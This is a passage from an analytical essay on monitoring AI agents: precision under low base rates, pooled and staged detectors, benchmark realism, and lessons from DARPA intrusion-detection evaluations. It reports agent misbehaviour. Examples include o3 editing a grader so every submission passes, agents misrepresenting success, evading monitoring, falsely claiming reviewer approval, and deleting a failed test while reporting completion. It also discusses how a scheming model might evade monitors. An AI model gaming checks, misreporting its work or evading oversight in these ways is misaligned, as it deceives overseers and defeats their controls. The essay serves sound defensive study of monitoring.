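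Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, which their labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two were on steps that were arguably already harmful, and one was plainly unjustified. An operator might well want to stop an agent that is drafting a phishing email, so the timing score understates how useful these monitors are.

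In the refusal twins, the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these twins, always before the agent had done anything the researchers counted as harmful. The monitor that judged the conversation usually flagged the refusal itself, with average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on most models, apparently because a message declining to help with fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud. The user's requests in these traces are suspicious, but the flags would mislead an operator who wants to know whether the agent misbehaved.

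### Causes the benchmark leaves out

Pramod and colleagues write that the monitor's task is "invariant to where the danger originated". They argue that an attacker's message does no harm until the agent acts on it, so the monitor should watch the agent's actions, whoever the attacker is. Researchers in AI control, who develop safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to subvert them, already monitor the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues regard AI control as a special case of their approach.

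The case for applying the same standard to misalignment still rests on argument, because the benchmark contains no traces of a model pursuing its own aims. It doesn't test jailbreaks or honest mistakes either. Mistakes may need different instructions, because the monitors rated how "malicious" an action was, and an agent that picks the wrong one of two similar addresses isn't malicious.

The traces may also be easier to judge than real ones. Gemma wrote both the agent's behaviour and the tool results, and language models labelled where the harm began in the split-up requests. A second model labelled 40 of the traces and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. For 426 of the injection traces, the researchers told Gemma to have the agent say concretely what it was about to do before carrying out the planted instruction. A misaligned model trying to avoid detection would have no reason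 to announce its actions.

OpenAI's reviewer has the same gap. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer shouldn't count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model might word a request to leave the sandbox so that it looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

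## False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag up to 10% of harmless traces, which is a workable limit on a benchmark. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 100,000 harmless runs a day would get 10,000 false alarms. If only a few runs a day were bad, its staff could open hundreds of alarms in a row without finding a bad run. So a monitor's usefulness depends on its precision, the share of its alarms that are true, which depends heavily on how rare bad runs are.

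### How the base rate determines precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A share bd of all runs are bad and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b)f are good and raise one anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same relation is often easier to use as odds:

true alarms : false alarms = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The first factor is the odds, before anyone checks a run, that it is bad. The second is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a bad run than a good one.

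Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

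He then imagines a computer site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 66%

If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. The detection rate has much less effect. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with the false alarm rate still at 1 in 100,000, reduces precision only to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. He compared published results with his requirement. The best detectors, including one from the evaluations run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to meeting it, but several others raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often.

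When misbehaviour is this rare, a monitor that raises no alarm is almost always correct, but this is little evidence that the monitor works well. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

Axelsson grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. One security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so. He knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He concluded that low precision would lead the officer to ignore every alarm.

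Some evidence now comes from people who supervise agents. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these requests. Hyrax describes a later test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which suggests that the later commands weren't simply harder to recognise. These users were in much the same position as Axelsson's officer, because nearly every interruption concerned something harmless, although a permission request is not quite an alarm.

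### Precision and base rates for agents

In tests by Li and colleagues, VIGIL, the monitor that checks agents against written rules, caught 95.8% of the runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. Nearly half the test runs were bad, and 89.6% of the alarms were correct. If only 1 run in 1,000 broke a rule, a rate chosen for illustration, the same monitor would flag 96 of the 100 bad runs in 100,000 and 9,990 of the 99,900 good ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct at that base rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower.

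The real base rate depends on what counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. Some merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If 2% of runs were bad, a monitor with VIGIL's rates would have a precision of 16%, which a review team might tolerate. Scheming appears to be far rarer, so a monitor for it would need a much lower false alarm rate.

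It also matters whether a false alarm rate applies to runs or to single actions. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If errors on different calls were independent, a run with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same unit. Axelsson noted the same problem for intrusion detectors and suggested that different kinds of intrusion might need different units.

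### Pooling the causes

Monitoring without regard to cause offers a partial answer to low base rates, because the bad runs from every cause add up. Suppose that in every 100,000 runs, a misaligned model is responsible for 1 bad run, misuse for 4 and prompt injection for 5. Suppose also that any detector, whether for one cause or for all three, catches 90% of its targets and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. All of these figures are invented for illustration. In a million runs, the results would be:

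| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Misuse detector | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Prompt injection detector | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| All three detectors, run side by side | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| One pooled detector | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

The pooled detector catches no more bad runs than the three separate ones, but it raises a third as many false alarms. This reduction depends on the separate detectors wrongly flagging different runs. If all three flagged the same 1,000 harmless runs, reviewers would have only those 1,000 to check, and pooling would have no advantage.

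The contested assumption is that the pooled detector is at least as accurate as the specialised ones. A broad definition of bad behaviour may cause more harmless runs to be flagged. If the pooled false alarm rate rose to 3 in 1,000, the advantage would disappear. The assumption is most plausible when different causes lead to the same forbidden action. For example, a rule against sending the supplier file to an unapproved address doesn't become less accurate because it covers both a thief and a planted instruction. The assumption is less plausible when the causes produce different behaviour. Axelsson acknowledged that his calculation treated all intrusions alike, although some are harder to detect than others.

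Pooling is less useful to anyone who is mainly worried about misalignment, because only one true alarm in ten concerns it. When false alarms are included, misalignment accounts for 9 of the pooled detector's 1,090 alarms, or 0.8%, slightly worse than the specialised detector's 0.9%. Pooling makes the average alarm more worth opening, because reviewers also find misuse and injections, but it doesn't make misalignment, the rarest cause, easier to find. Reviewers who are used to finding injections may also attribute a rare case of misalignment to an injection, and miss a fault that every copy of the model shares.

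### Does accuracy carry over from one kind of misbehaviour to another?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, provide some evidence on the contested premise. They tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair misbehaves and the other is a benign response to the same or a matching task. The misbehaviour falls into three categories:

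- safety and permission violations, such as writing insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer
- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing what the task intended

The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. But some models did better than others on both measures, so choosing a better monitor can improve precision without reducing detection.

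The errors also differed by category. When the researchers told the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms in that category. For sycophancy, they raised few false alarms but still missed many cases, probably because no single passage shows that a cue has distorted the reasoning. A single pair of error rates for a pooled monitor would not show these differences.

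The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a monitor. Training it on insecure code reduced its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy in question answering produced low miss rates in almost every category, but also false alarm rates between 64% and 93%. Training on the full dataset lowered false alarms overall and improved the detection of safety violations, but raised the miss rate for specification gaming from 49% to 70%.

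This is a reason not to assume that a monitor trained on common, obvious misbehaviour will also catch the rare and subtle kind. It is weaker evidence against pooling by cause, because the categories are kinds of behaviour, which don't match causes one-to-one, and because many of the samples are answers to questions rather than runs in which an agent uses tools.

### AI auditors and labelled transcripts

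Monitors have done better on MALT, a dataset of real agent transcripts published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. In some, the agent reward hacks (gets a good score by cheating), and in others it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability). The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs at a false alarm rate of 5%, according to METR (2025).

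Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models as well as two that METR had used. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared a code library with its grading program and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

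A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. With 98% detection and a 5% false alarm rate, precision is 40% only if about 1 run in 30 is bad. If 1 run in 1,000 were bad, there would be about 51 false alarms for each real catch, and precision would be about 2%.

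MALT can't show which base rate is realistic. METR found its examples of reward hacking by searching for suspicious scores and keywords, and it warns that their frequency in the dataset is not a meaningful base rate. It produced the sandbagging runs by instructing a model to sandbag and then editing mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. METR says the results are often more obvious than a real attempt might be.

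The dataset is also too small to show that a monitor has a very low false alarm rate. METR manually confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be too high if only 1 run in 100,000 were bad. Another 8,229 runs are presumed benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which means many apparent false alarms might be correct detections.

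Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. An estimate is possible because known error rates can be corrected for. If the auditors flag a share q of all runs, then

b = (q − f) / (d − f)

If auditors catch 98% of bad runs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, a 7% flag rate implies that about 2% of runs are bad. This method of estimation fails when bad runs are very rare. If 1 in 1,000 runs were bad, the auditors would flag 5.09% of runs, and almost all of those flags would be false. If the true false alarm rate were then 4.9% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimated share of bad runs would fall to zero.

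### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that a large deployment can send people few alarms. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the system's first five months. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each run in full, including the agent's reasoning, and assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the run's end. Roughly 1,000 alerts went to human reviewers, all of moderate severity. No run reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

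Even if all of these alerts had been false, the false alarm rate at the moderate level would have been no more than about 1 in 10,000, because there were tens of millions of runs. That is much closer to Axelsson's requirement than the rates in most tests of agent monitors. But a low alarm rate doesn't mean that precision was high or that the monitor missed little. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, so we can't tell from the total how often an alert in ordinary work was true.

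The severity levels probably explain much of the low workload. OpenAI labels some behaviours "common", such as working around restrictions or misreporting what the agent did, though each affects less than 1% of traffic. A behaviour that affected 0.1% of tens of millions of runs would still occur at least 10,000 times, far more than the number of alerts people reviewed.

The detection rate is less certain. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they hadn't reported. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real traffic. It also tested the monitor on agents that tried to sabotage its code covertly. The monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI called the test unrealistically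 straightforward in many ways. Radar Digital's *OpenAI: audit finds flaws in agent monitoring* (2026) reports that an outside audit in October 2026 found flaws that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws.

### Checking in stages

A common way to reduce false alarms is to run a quick filter, followed by a more careful review of whatever it flags. In Anthropic's auto mode, the filter gives a one-word verdict on an action and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.

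| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The review removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught, and it can't catch anything the filter let through. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision on overeager actions would rise from about 1% to 17%. The miss rate, also 17%, comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

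These rates may also change with the kind of action. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test on 253 actions, with tasks that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. It was therefore no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one, so an alarm on those tasks was not evidence of misbehaviour. The tasks were meant to be ambiguous, so these results do not estimate performance in everyday work, but they show that precision calculated from error rates on easier cases can be badly wrong.

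Stages can also save money. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used fixed rules to choose which actions a language model should examine. Some rules match one action, such as a risky shell command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which served as the auditor, also revised the rules and the auditing instructions over five rounds, and the researchers kept a revision only if it increased

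J = detection rate − false alarm rate − λ(C/C₀)

Here C is the average number of tokens (units of text that a model processes) that auditing uses per run, C₀ is the same figure before any revision, and λ, set at 0.1, sets how much weight token use gets. On 149 test runs, the staged system used 14.6 thousand tokens per run, compared with 47.8 thousand when the model examined every action. The detection rate fell from 81.5% to 72.8%, and the false alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%.

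The saving is more convincing than the reduction in false alarms. Only 68 of the test runs were safe, and false alarms among them fell from eight to four. On a separate set of 33 safe validation runs, tuning raised the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 24.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the test results imply that about 1.2% of alarms would be correct with stages and 0.7% without, so nearly all would still be false.

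The full audit caught ten bad runs that the staged system missed. In five of them, the rules missed the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number without the button or link text, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. A cheap first stage saves money by filtering out most of the trace, but some of the evidence therefore never reaches the careful stage.

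### Ranking runs and waiting for more alarms

An organisation can also have the monitor rank runs by suspicion, then review as many of the most suspicious as its staff have time for. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are bad and reviewers can open 200. A monitor with VIGIL's rates that gives only yes-or-no verdicts would raise about 10,000 alarms, and a random 200 of them would contain about two bad runs. Now suppose another monitor scores each run, and a threshold that flags only 1 in 1,000 good runs still catches 60% of the bad ones. Reviewers could open all 160 flagged runs and find 60 bad ones.

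Nobody opens the other 40, however, and these may well include the subtlest cases. The result also depends on how the monitor performs at very low false alarm rates. A good AUC doesn't guarantee good performance there, because AUC averages over many false alarm rates that are too high for any review team to handle. METR says its monitors can be useful where people have time to check some false alarms, but still need significant improvement where very few are acceptable. If the ranking reflects only how likely a run is to be bad, common minor offences may also take up the review time needed for rare serious ones. An organisation can give more weight to severity, but it will then open more false alarms about serious harm.

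Another option is to wait for several alarms about the same agent or user. Each alarm from a monitor with VIGIL's rates multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 95.8/10, or about 9.6. If 1 agent in 1,000 is persistently bad and errors on different runs are independent, the probability that an agent is bad rises from 0.1% to about 1% after one alarm, 8% after two in a row and 47% after three.

But errors are often not independent. VIGIL's faulty calendar rule, for example, would flag an agent every time it legitimately moved a single event, so three alarms would be little more informative than one. Waiting for several alarms can also miss harm that happens only once. Zhang and colleagues' system flags a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". In the other five bad runs it missed, the auditor did examine the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to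 reach that threshold.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models an intrusion detector at a site where few users are hackers, and derives the optimal time for the operator to wait before acting on a signal. The optimal policy is difficult to use in many situations, so the paper also offers a simpler one that ignores later consequences. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting makes sense when a suspected intruder is still doing little damage. It would not help the manufacturer in the invoice example, because the supplier file leaves the company with the first email.

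Where waiting is too dangerous, an operator can make false alarms cheaper instead. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to continue, so the mistake costs one retry. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, h the cost of the harm that a block prevents, and c the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is worthwhile when

ph > (1 − p)c

Suppose a leaked file would take 1,000 minutes to fix and an unnecessary retry takes one minute. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of alarms are true, so VIGIL's precision of about 1% would be enough. But if a person had to spend 20 minutes investigating every alarm before deciding whether to block, precision would have to exceed 2% to justify the time.

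## What tests of intrusion detectors showed

These calculations are only as accurate as the error rates they use, which come from tests. A monitor can look better in a test than in real use if the test's attacks are easy to spot or its harmless activity is tidier than real activity. Researchers in intrusion detection ran into both problems around 2000, when they tried many detectors on the same data. Some of the attacks were of kinds the detectors' designers had never seen, so the results are also evidence about which approach is better at finding misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance.

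### A simulated air base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA. It needed weeks of network traffic containing known attacks, but it couldn't attack a working base or publish the base's traffic, so it simulated the network of a fictional air base. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe the simulation in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. The attacks targeted a few real computers. Software imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. It also made a handful of computers look like thousands on the internet outside the base. The lab based the mix of services and the daily pattern of traffic on measurements from a small Air Force base.

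For the blind test, each research group first developed its system on several weeks of data with the attacks marked. It then received two weeks of unmarked data and sent back a list of alerts. In 1999, an alert counted as a detection if it identified the right victim and came during the attack, usually allowing a minute before or after. Any other alert was a false alarm. The laboratory judged each system only on the kinds of attack that its designers said it should detect.

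Lippmann and colleagues counted false alarms per day rather than as a share of harmless events. A daily count avoids disputes over whether to count packets, sessions or runs, and it shows how much work the alarms will create. The researchers considered a system with hundreds of false alarms a day too expensive to use. For the 1999 tests, they reported the best detection rate each system reached with at most 10 false alarms a day.

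The 1998 evaluation contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types. A type was "old" if the marked data included examples of it and "new" if it appeared only in the test. The best systems found over 60% of probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, and over 60% of attacks in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers, whether the attacks were old or new. Among denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine, and break-ins by outsiders, they found roughly 80% of the old attacks but fewer than 25% of the new ones, even at high false alarm rates.

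The laboratory designed the 1999 evaluation to test detection of new attacks more thoroughly. Eight groups entered 18 systems, which faced more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The best system in each category detected, on average, 72% of old attacks in their plain form and 19% of new ones. Ten types escaped every system, and only four of those were new. Another four were stealthy versions of known attacks, and two were old attacks in plain form.

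Signature-based systems missed new attacks because nobody had written signatures for them, and existing signatures often didn't match variants of old attacks. Some rules had thresholds that only a fast scan would cross, so an attacker who scanned slowly could collect the same information unnoticed. Other systems never read the part of the traffic where the attack took place. Any monitor can fail this way, including one that records an AI agent launching a script but not what the script does.

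### Detection without a signature

The most encouraging result for anomaly detection in 1999 came from a detector that analysed the system calls of programs on a computer running Solaris, a version of Unix. It caught all 11 attacks in which a user gained an administrator's powers, as did the two best rule-based systems. All 11 were of known types, five in their plain form and six in stealthy versions, but the detector caught them without needing signatures that described them. This is good evidence for the method that Forrest's group had introduced, though it comes from one computer and 11 attacks. Some other anomaly detectors produced more than 10 false alarms a day at their best detection rates.

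Specifications had mixed results. R. Sekar and Prem Uppuluri entered a system that checked network traffic against hand-written rules. Its detection rate exceeded 40% only for probes, at 50% against the Solaris machine and 60% against Linux. Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, then reported better results from specifications of how programs should behave. They used the laboratory's 1999 data and took part in a separate online evaluation that year. They concluded that effective specifications took only modest effort to write and detected both known and unknown attacks with very few false alarms.

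Advocates of specification would predict that outcome, but the assessment comes from the system's own designers. It also concerns programs whose proper behaviour an expert can write down. Scans and floods are harder to specify because they can consist entirely of packets that the network's rules permit.

### Statistics on top of a specification

In 2002, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, dealt with scans by learning how often permitted events occur. They began with a specification of the gateway, the machine that passes packets between an organisation's network and the internet. In simplified form, it describes what can happen to a packet that arrives from outside for a machine on the internal network:

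1. The gateway receives the packet and the monitor starts waiting.
2. If the gateway relays the packet to the internal network, the monitor marks it as done.
3. If the gateway hasn't relayed the packet within 60 seconds, the monitor records a timeout and also marks it as done.

Timeouts occur in legitimate use, because people mistype addresses and machines break down. But an attacker may send a packet to each of an organisation's addresses to find out which are in use. Many of the addresses don't exist, so the gateway can't deliver those packets and the number of timeouts jumps. Sekar and colleagues could detect this sweep without giving their system any information about sweeps.

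During training, the system counted how often each step in the specification occurred, over periods ranging from a thousandth of a second to about a quarter of an hour. Short periods reveal fast attacks quickly, and long ones reveal slow attacks eventually. It sorted the counts into bins that grew geometrically. If m is the highest bin that any count reached in training and m′ is the highest bin reached later, the system raised an alarm when

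m′ − m > 1

Suppose the bins are 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, and no second of the training data contained more than 3 timeouts. A second with 5 timeouts passes because it is only one bin higher, but a second with 8 is two bins higher and raises an alarm.

On the 1999 data, the system detected all 43 probes and denial-of-service attacks within its scope and raised an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. Some probes consisted of only three packets, each from a different machine. Commercial and research detectors often had counters designed specifically for such probes. Sekar and colleagues instead monitored every step of their specification, without selecting the steps that known attacks would disturb.

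The test was narrow, however. Sekar and colleagues wrote specifications for only two network protocols, and they left out six types of attack that depend on a single packet, because their statistics respond only to repetition. They also left out attacks that were visible only in traffic recorded inside the base, and a few where the recording was damaged. Lippmann and colleagues list 37 probes and 65 denial-of-service attacks in the 1999 evaluation, so the perfect score covers fewer than half of these attacks. Sekar and colleagues ran their test after the blind evaluation had ended, when researchers could already study the attacks.

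Even so, the result weakens the case for choosing between specification and anomaly detection. The specification defines which events to count, and learning establishes how many are normal. An operator could combine the two for agents as well. Under the manufacturer's rule, the invoice agent must get an address approved before it emails a file there. An agent that tries 40 addresses and gets 40 refusals hasn't broken the rule, because it hasn't sent anything. A monitor that had learned how many refusals a normal run contains would flag the run, whether the agent was guessing at a misspelt address or looking for a way to get the file out.

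### Doubts about the simulated traffic

In a 2000 critique of the DARPA evaluations, John McHugh objected, among other things, that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) also notes his criticism that attacks were unrealistically common, a compromise that kept the dataset to a manageable size.

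The 1999 test contained 201 attacks in two weeks, or about 20 per working day. A system that caught half of them with 10 false alarms a day would raise one true alarm for every false one. At a base attacked once every ten working days, the same system would raise about 200 false alarms for each true one.

Mahoney and Chan then examined the harmless traffic. They suspected that some detectors were reacting to quirks of the simulation, so they built one that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training it recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm at any other value, at most once a minute. One version checked the third byte of the sender's internet address.

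This detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the whole test. The four best systems in the official evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were supposed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university department's server, one hour for each simulated hour, and adjusted the timestamps so that all the traffic seemed to come from the same network. The detector raised no alarms and missed every attack, because the real traffic in the training data already contained every value of the byte.

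The simulation's incoming connections came from only 29 addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, so an attacker's address was usually unfamiliar. An unfamiliar address revealed even attacks on public web servers, which normally get unfamiliar visitors. Visitors to the simulated websites used 5 kinds of browser or other software, compared with 807 on the real website. Real traffic also contained harmless oddities that the simulation lacked, such as malformed packets and misspelt commands, which an anomaly detector is likely to flag.

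Mahoney and Chan repeated the comparison with more serious detectors, including four that Mahoney had helped develop. They counted a detection as legitimate only if the detector reacted to something the attack could plausibly change. The table shows the number of attacks detected with 100 false alarms, and in brackets the number of legitimate detections.

| Detector | Simulated traffic | With real traffic added |
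|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

The detectors had made most of the lost detections for the wrong reasons. But with real traffic they also lost many legitimate detections, because unusual but harmless traffic used up the allowance of 100 false alarms. The published scores therefore overstated both how well the detectors caught attacks for the right reasons and how useful they would have been.

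The comparison is limited because the real traffic came from one server and probably contained some attacks, and Mahoney and Chan admit that their judgements of legitimacy were somewhat subjective. They also say the quirks wouldn't affect signature detectors and probably didn't affect the records kept by the victim computers, which were real machines running real software. The objection therefore probably doesn't apply to the good result for system calls on Solaris.

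Sekar and colleagues' result is harder to judge. They acknowledged the questions about the data's realism, and Mahoney and Chan didn't test their system. The system counted steps in a protocol, so it didn't depend on an attacker's address being unfamiliar. But malformed packets and failed deliveries also show up as unusual steps, and the simulation had too few malformed packets. On a real network, the system would probably have raised more than 5.5 false alarms a day.

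### Why few operators used learned detectors

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but the systems operators used still relied mostly on signatures. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, given that machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products. They argued that intrusion detection differs from these tasks in several ways that researchers had paid too little attention to.

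Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary email, and a new message usually resembles one or the other. An anomaly detector typically has examples only of normal activity. That works in a "closed world", where the examples cover everything normal, but no sample of network traffic is that complete. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is more promising for finding variants of known attacks than for finding new ones, although the ability to find new ones was anomaly detection's main attraction.

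Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, and the shop loses little by making it. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion may do serious damage. Axelsson had shown that the rarity of attacks makes the problem worse.

Sommer and Paxson also described a difficulty they called the semantic gap. An anomaly detector can report that a computer sent ten times its usual amount of data last night, but an operator needs to know whether the cause was theft or a new backup system. The answer depends partly on local rules, since one organisation may forbid file sharing that another allows. A detector trained only on traffic has no access to those rules.

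Normal traffic also varies far more than researchers tended to assume. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change enormously within minutes, even when no one is misbehaving. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but they can hide a short attack.

Finally, good tests were hard to arrange. Organisations rarely share their traffic, because it contains private messages and reveals how their networks work. The public DARPA data was already more than ten years old, and researchers had known about its faults for most of that time. Sommer and Paxson considered evaluation perhaps the hardest part of the work. They advised researchers to give a detector a narrow, well-defined target and to find out why it produced both its correct detections and its false alarms. Mahoney and Chan had discovered the quirks of the DARPA data by examining a detector's results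 in this way.

Even if these arguments are right, anomaly detection could still work. It should do best where normal behaviour is limited and stable and where an unusual event has an obvious meaning. System calls from a small Unix program fit that description, as do TraceAegis's agents with their fixed workflows, but a general assistant with thousands of users doesn't.

Language models give advocates of learned monitors a partial reply, because they reduce the problem of finding unfamiliar behaviour without removing it. A model that has read about fraud, sabotage and stolen passwords doesn't have to learn what is wrong from normal traces alone. It can also read the company's rules and explain why an unusual run matters, which narrows the semantic gap. But it still tends to recognise behaviour that resembles what it knows, as Zhong and colleagues found when Claude Opus 4.6 missed an agent's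 exploit on SWE-bench.

The problems with testing have lasted too. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. Each paper had at least three of the ten faults they looked for, which included using unrepresentative data, ignoring the base rate and testing only in the laboratory. In one case study, a simple statistical method detected an infection of networked devices better than a set of neural networks did. Mahoney and Chan had shown nearly 20 years earlier why researchers should try a simple method first.

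### Lessons for tests of agent monitors

Developers testing agent monitors also have few real examples. Before they release an agent, they have no record of the harm it will do, so they fabricate traces in which an agent attacks and measure how many of the attacks the monitor misses. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as examples of this practice. When AISI's researchers kept the monitor the same and varied the attack policy (the method of generating attacks), the share of successful attacks it missed ranged from 0.2% to 23%.

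A developer who reported only the lower figure would give an accurate result for one set of attacks but a poor guide to what the monitor would miss in use. AISI says that showing synthetic attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem. Reporting a range across several attack policies would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of policy, though real attacks could still fall outside that range.

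Artificial traces can also contain the kind of accidental clue that Mahoney and Chan found. TrajAD's bad runs contain text that a language model wrote after the planted error, while its good runs came from an existing collection, so a classifier might learn to recognise the model's writing instead of the error. The Oxford benchmark has less of this risk because Gemma wrote much of both the harmful and the harmless traces.

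Benchmark designers could use Mahoney and Chan's method to check for clues that reveal the answers. They would build a detector that sees only something irrelevant, such as how often a trace uses common words like "the" and "which". If that detector separates good runs from bad ones, the benchmark contains such clues. Designers could also mix planted attacks into traces of real work, since even a realistic attack is too easy to find when the surrounding data is artificially neat.

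Real misbehaviour can look very much like ordinary work. Zhang describes a coding agent asked to update a set of tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the deletion but called the main work complete. The episode does not resemble the phishing schemes and bank transfers in many benchmarks, so a monitor that does well on those may miss a deleted test.

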